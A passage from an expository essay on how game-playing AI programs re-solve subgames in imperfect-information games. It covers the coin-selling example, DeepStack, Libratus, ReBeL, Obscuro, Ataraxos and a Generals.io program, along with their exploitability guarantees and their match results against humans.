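The guarantee allows improvement but doesn't ensure it. A guesser who never forfeits meets both limits with any h from ½ to ¾. The owner can average 25 cents when h is ½, but 50 cents when h is ¾, which is no less than before. The blueprint is also a valid solution.

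To do better, the guesser needs to know what the owner would get by selling, which is 50 cents with heads and −50 cents with tails. The owner has no reason to prefer playing if it pays no more than selling, so 1 − 2h can't exceed 0.5 for heads, and 2h − 1 can't exceed −0.5 for tails. Only h = ¼ satisfies both limits, so these two numbers are all the guesser needs to remember about the sale to recover the optimal strategy.

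Counting what the opponent gave up creates a problem for an agent that decides on demand. In another of Brown and Sandholm's examples, choosing to play leads at random to one of two identical guessing games, and under the blueprint the guesser says heads half the time in both. The guesser could instead always say tails in the first game and follow the blueprint in the second. An owner with heads would then earn a dollar in the first game and 0 in the second, averaging 50 cents, which is no more than selling would earn. An owner with tails would average −50 cents, so this strategy is optimal for the guesser.

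But a guesser who reaches the second game will reason the same way and always say tails there too. Playing on heads is then worth a dollar, and the owner averages 25 cents over both coins, the same as against the blueprint. The guesser has used the same 50 cents of slack twice. Brown and Sandholm point out that a player who re-solves whichever subgame comes up is in effect re-solving all of them, so the concessions must be safe when added together. Limiting the owner to 50 cents on heads in each game solves the problem.

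### Playing without a stored strategy

Burch and colleagues' version of re-solving starts with an existing strategy. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) introduced a poker program that never has a complete strategy. DeepStack plays heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two private cards, share up to five public cards and can bet any amount up to a large maximum. The game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to store a choice for each.

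DeepStack keeps two lists as it plays. The first gives the probability that it holds each of the 1,326 possible hands, based only on its actions and the public cards. The second gives a what-if value for each hand the opponent might hold. The program uses both lists in what Moravčík and colleagues call continual re-solving.

1. When it has to act, it solves the game from the current public situation onwards. It picks an action at random with the probabilities it has calculated, then discards the strategy.
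2. After acting, it replaces the opponent's values with those from the solution for the action it took. It also updates its own list. If it would usually bet with two aces and rarely with weaker hands, for example, a bet makes two aces more likely.
3. When new public cards appear, it takes the opponent's values for those cards from its last solution, and removes any hands that are now impossible.
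4. When the opponent acts, it leaves both lists alone.

The last step is surprising, since poker players normally try to infer an opponent's cards from their bets. DeepStack doesn't have to, because the second list limits what the opponent can earn with each possible hand, however they have bet.

DeepStack still can't search to the end of most games, so it stops after a few actions and estimates the rest, as Shannon's chess program did. In chess the estimate is one number for each position, but a poker hand's value depends on which other hands each player might hold. Its estimate therefore takes as input the probability that each player holds each possible hand, and returns a value for every hand. DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes. With both shortcuts, each problem has about ten million decision points, and DeepStack solves it in under five seconds.

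Moravčík and colleagues prove that, without the restriction on bet sizes, the strategy's exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the largest error in the estimates, T is the number of rounds of calculation for each decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Four times as much calculation during play halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. To reduce that, the program needs better estimates, which it has to prepare beforehand.

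DeepStack can compute its choices on demand only because it has learned in advance what situations are worth. A neural network supplies these estimates. To train the main network, Moravčík and colleagues generated and solved ten million random poker situations, which took over 175 years of processor time across 6,144 cores. A second network took half a year on a graphics processor. DeepStack also caches its solutions for the first round of betting, before any public cards appear, and reuses them whenever the same bets recur. Its median thinking time was 0.04 seconds in that round and 5.9 seconds in the next.

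### The poker matches

DeepStack played 33 professional poker players from 17 countries between 7 November and 12 December 2016. It won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet at the start of a hand) per hand over 44,852 hands. Professionals consider a margin of 50 thousandths sizeable, and a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. Eleven of the professionals finished the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play. After an adjustment for luck, DeepStack was ahead of all eleven, and its lead was statistically significant against ten.

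Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opposition in January 2017, when it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in this form of poker. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* puts its final lead at $1,766,250 in chips. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists and that nobody had shown DeepStack could beat the leading earlier programs. DeepStack's larger margin therefore doesn't mean that it was the better player.

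Libratus relied more on advance preparation. It usually followed a detailed blueprint for the first two rounds of betting and calculated its strategy during play from the third. Overnight, it worked out responses to the bet sizes that its opponents had used most and that its blueprint handled worst, much as Horvitz's programs used idle time to prepare for likely problems. Using only its unadjusted blueprint, Libratus lost to Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program, by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is within the margin of error. With calculation during play, it beat the same program by 63 thousandths.

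Head-to-head results don't measure how a strategy would do against an opponent who knew its weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm therefore calculated exploitability exactly in three simplified poker games, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
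| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did best in one game and nearly as well as safe solving in another. But in the large two-round game it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint, a failure that testing in the other two games would not have revealed.

Libratus's "safe" method replaced the blueprint's strict limits with estimates of what the opponent could earn against the best available strategy, because the strict version tends to be too cautious. If these estimates are wrong by at most Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one the program could have reached by changing only the subgames.

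A rough blueprint can supply good estimates even when its own play is poor. In one simplified game, perfect play earns the second player 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A blueprint based on a version of the game 0.02 per cent as large gave an estimate of 35 thousandths, although a perfect opponent could win 112 thousandths per hand against its first-player strategy. Storing values from a rough solution and recomputing the actions can therefore be better than storing the actions.

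### How much does the agent need to remember?

A later poker program, ReBeL, suggests a more general way to describe what an agent must keep track of. Brown and colleagues add to the visible position the probability of each private hand that each player might hold, and call the result a "public belief state". If two players each receive one card from a pack of 52, the state includes 104 probabilities. In two-player zero-sum games, each public belief state has a single value, as a chess position does. ReBeL used these values to learn by playing against itself, and beat a top professional at the form of poker that DeepStack and Libratus played.

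An agent that values options on demand may not be able to determine their values from the options alone. Estimating utilities from only the visible situation works in chess, but in the coin game it doesn't show whether the agent should say heads a quarter or three quarters of the time. The agent can still solve one situation at a time without storing a utility for every other, but it has to keep a summary of the other situations, either as the opponent's what-if values or as the probabilities of what each player might know.

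In poker the summary is short enough to handle, but some games hide much more information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to. A player's observations may be consistent with a million or more positions. When each player also considers what the other thinks they think, the number of relevant positions can reach 10¹⁸.

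Obscuro samples a few hundred of the positions that fit what it has seen, rather than considering them all. It also ignores a position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. Zhang and Sandholm accept that this isn't always sound in theory, since an ignored position could affect the right move. Even so, the program beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4. It ran on consumer hardware and searched during play, but it evaluated positions with a neural network from Stockfish, an existing chess program. The full version scored 82 per cent against a version that instead evaluated positions by counting pieces and visible squares.

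Doubling Obscuro's time per move helped, but the gain shrank as the time grew. With an eighth of a second per move, it scored 56.4 per cent against a copy with half that time. With 16 seconds, it scored 52.3 per cent against a copy with 8.

The board game Stratego has over 10³³ possible arrangements of hidden pieces, so a program can't list a value for each. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program trained for a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos first learns a strategy by playing against itself. Then, at each move of a game, it uses a second trained network to predict likely arrangements, plays out the candidate moves and makes one small adjustment to the learned strategy. It won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player.

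Because Ataraxos makes only one adjustment, it can't move far from its learned strategy, but it has limited room to improve. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) lets a program continue adjusting, with a penalty for moving away from the learned strategy. If that strategy has exploitability ε and the penalty has weight η, the paper proves that the two players' strategies can move a total distance of at most ε/η, by a standard measure of how far strategies differ, so a good strategy changes little. The program won over 80 per cent of its Battleship games against an opponent that didn't calculate during play. But when the program applies the method only to the situation it has reached, its exploitability in the whole game can still rise, so the penalty doesn't fully replace the opponent's what-if values.

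A program can also do most of its computation beforehand, during training. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors to play a fast strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

The proofs for re-solving and for ReBeL apply only to two-player zero-sum games. Ataraxos also did well in Hanabi, where the players cooperate, and in *dou dizhu*, where one plays against two. An earlier program, Pluribus, beat elite professionals at poker with more than two players. These successes suggest that the methods can work more widely, but without the same guarantee. To re-solve a rent negotiation safely, a tenant would also need to know what the landlord could get from other tenants, which they can't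 calculate from a set of rules as they could in poker.
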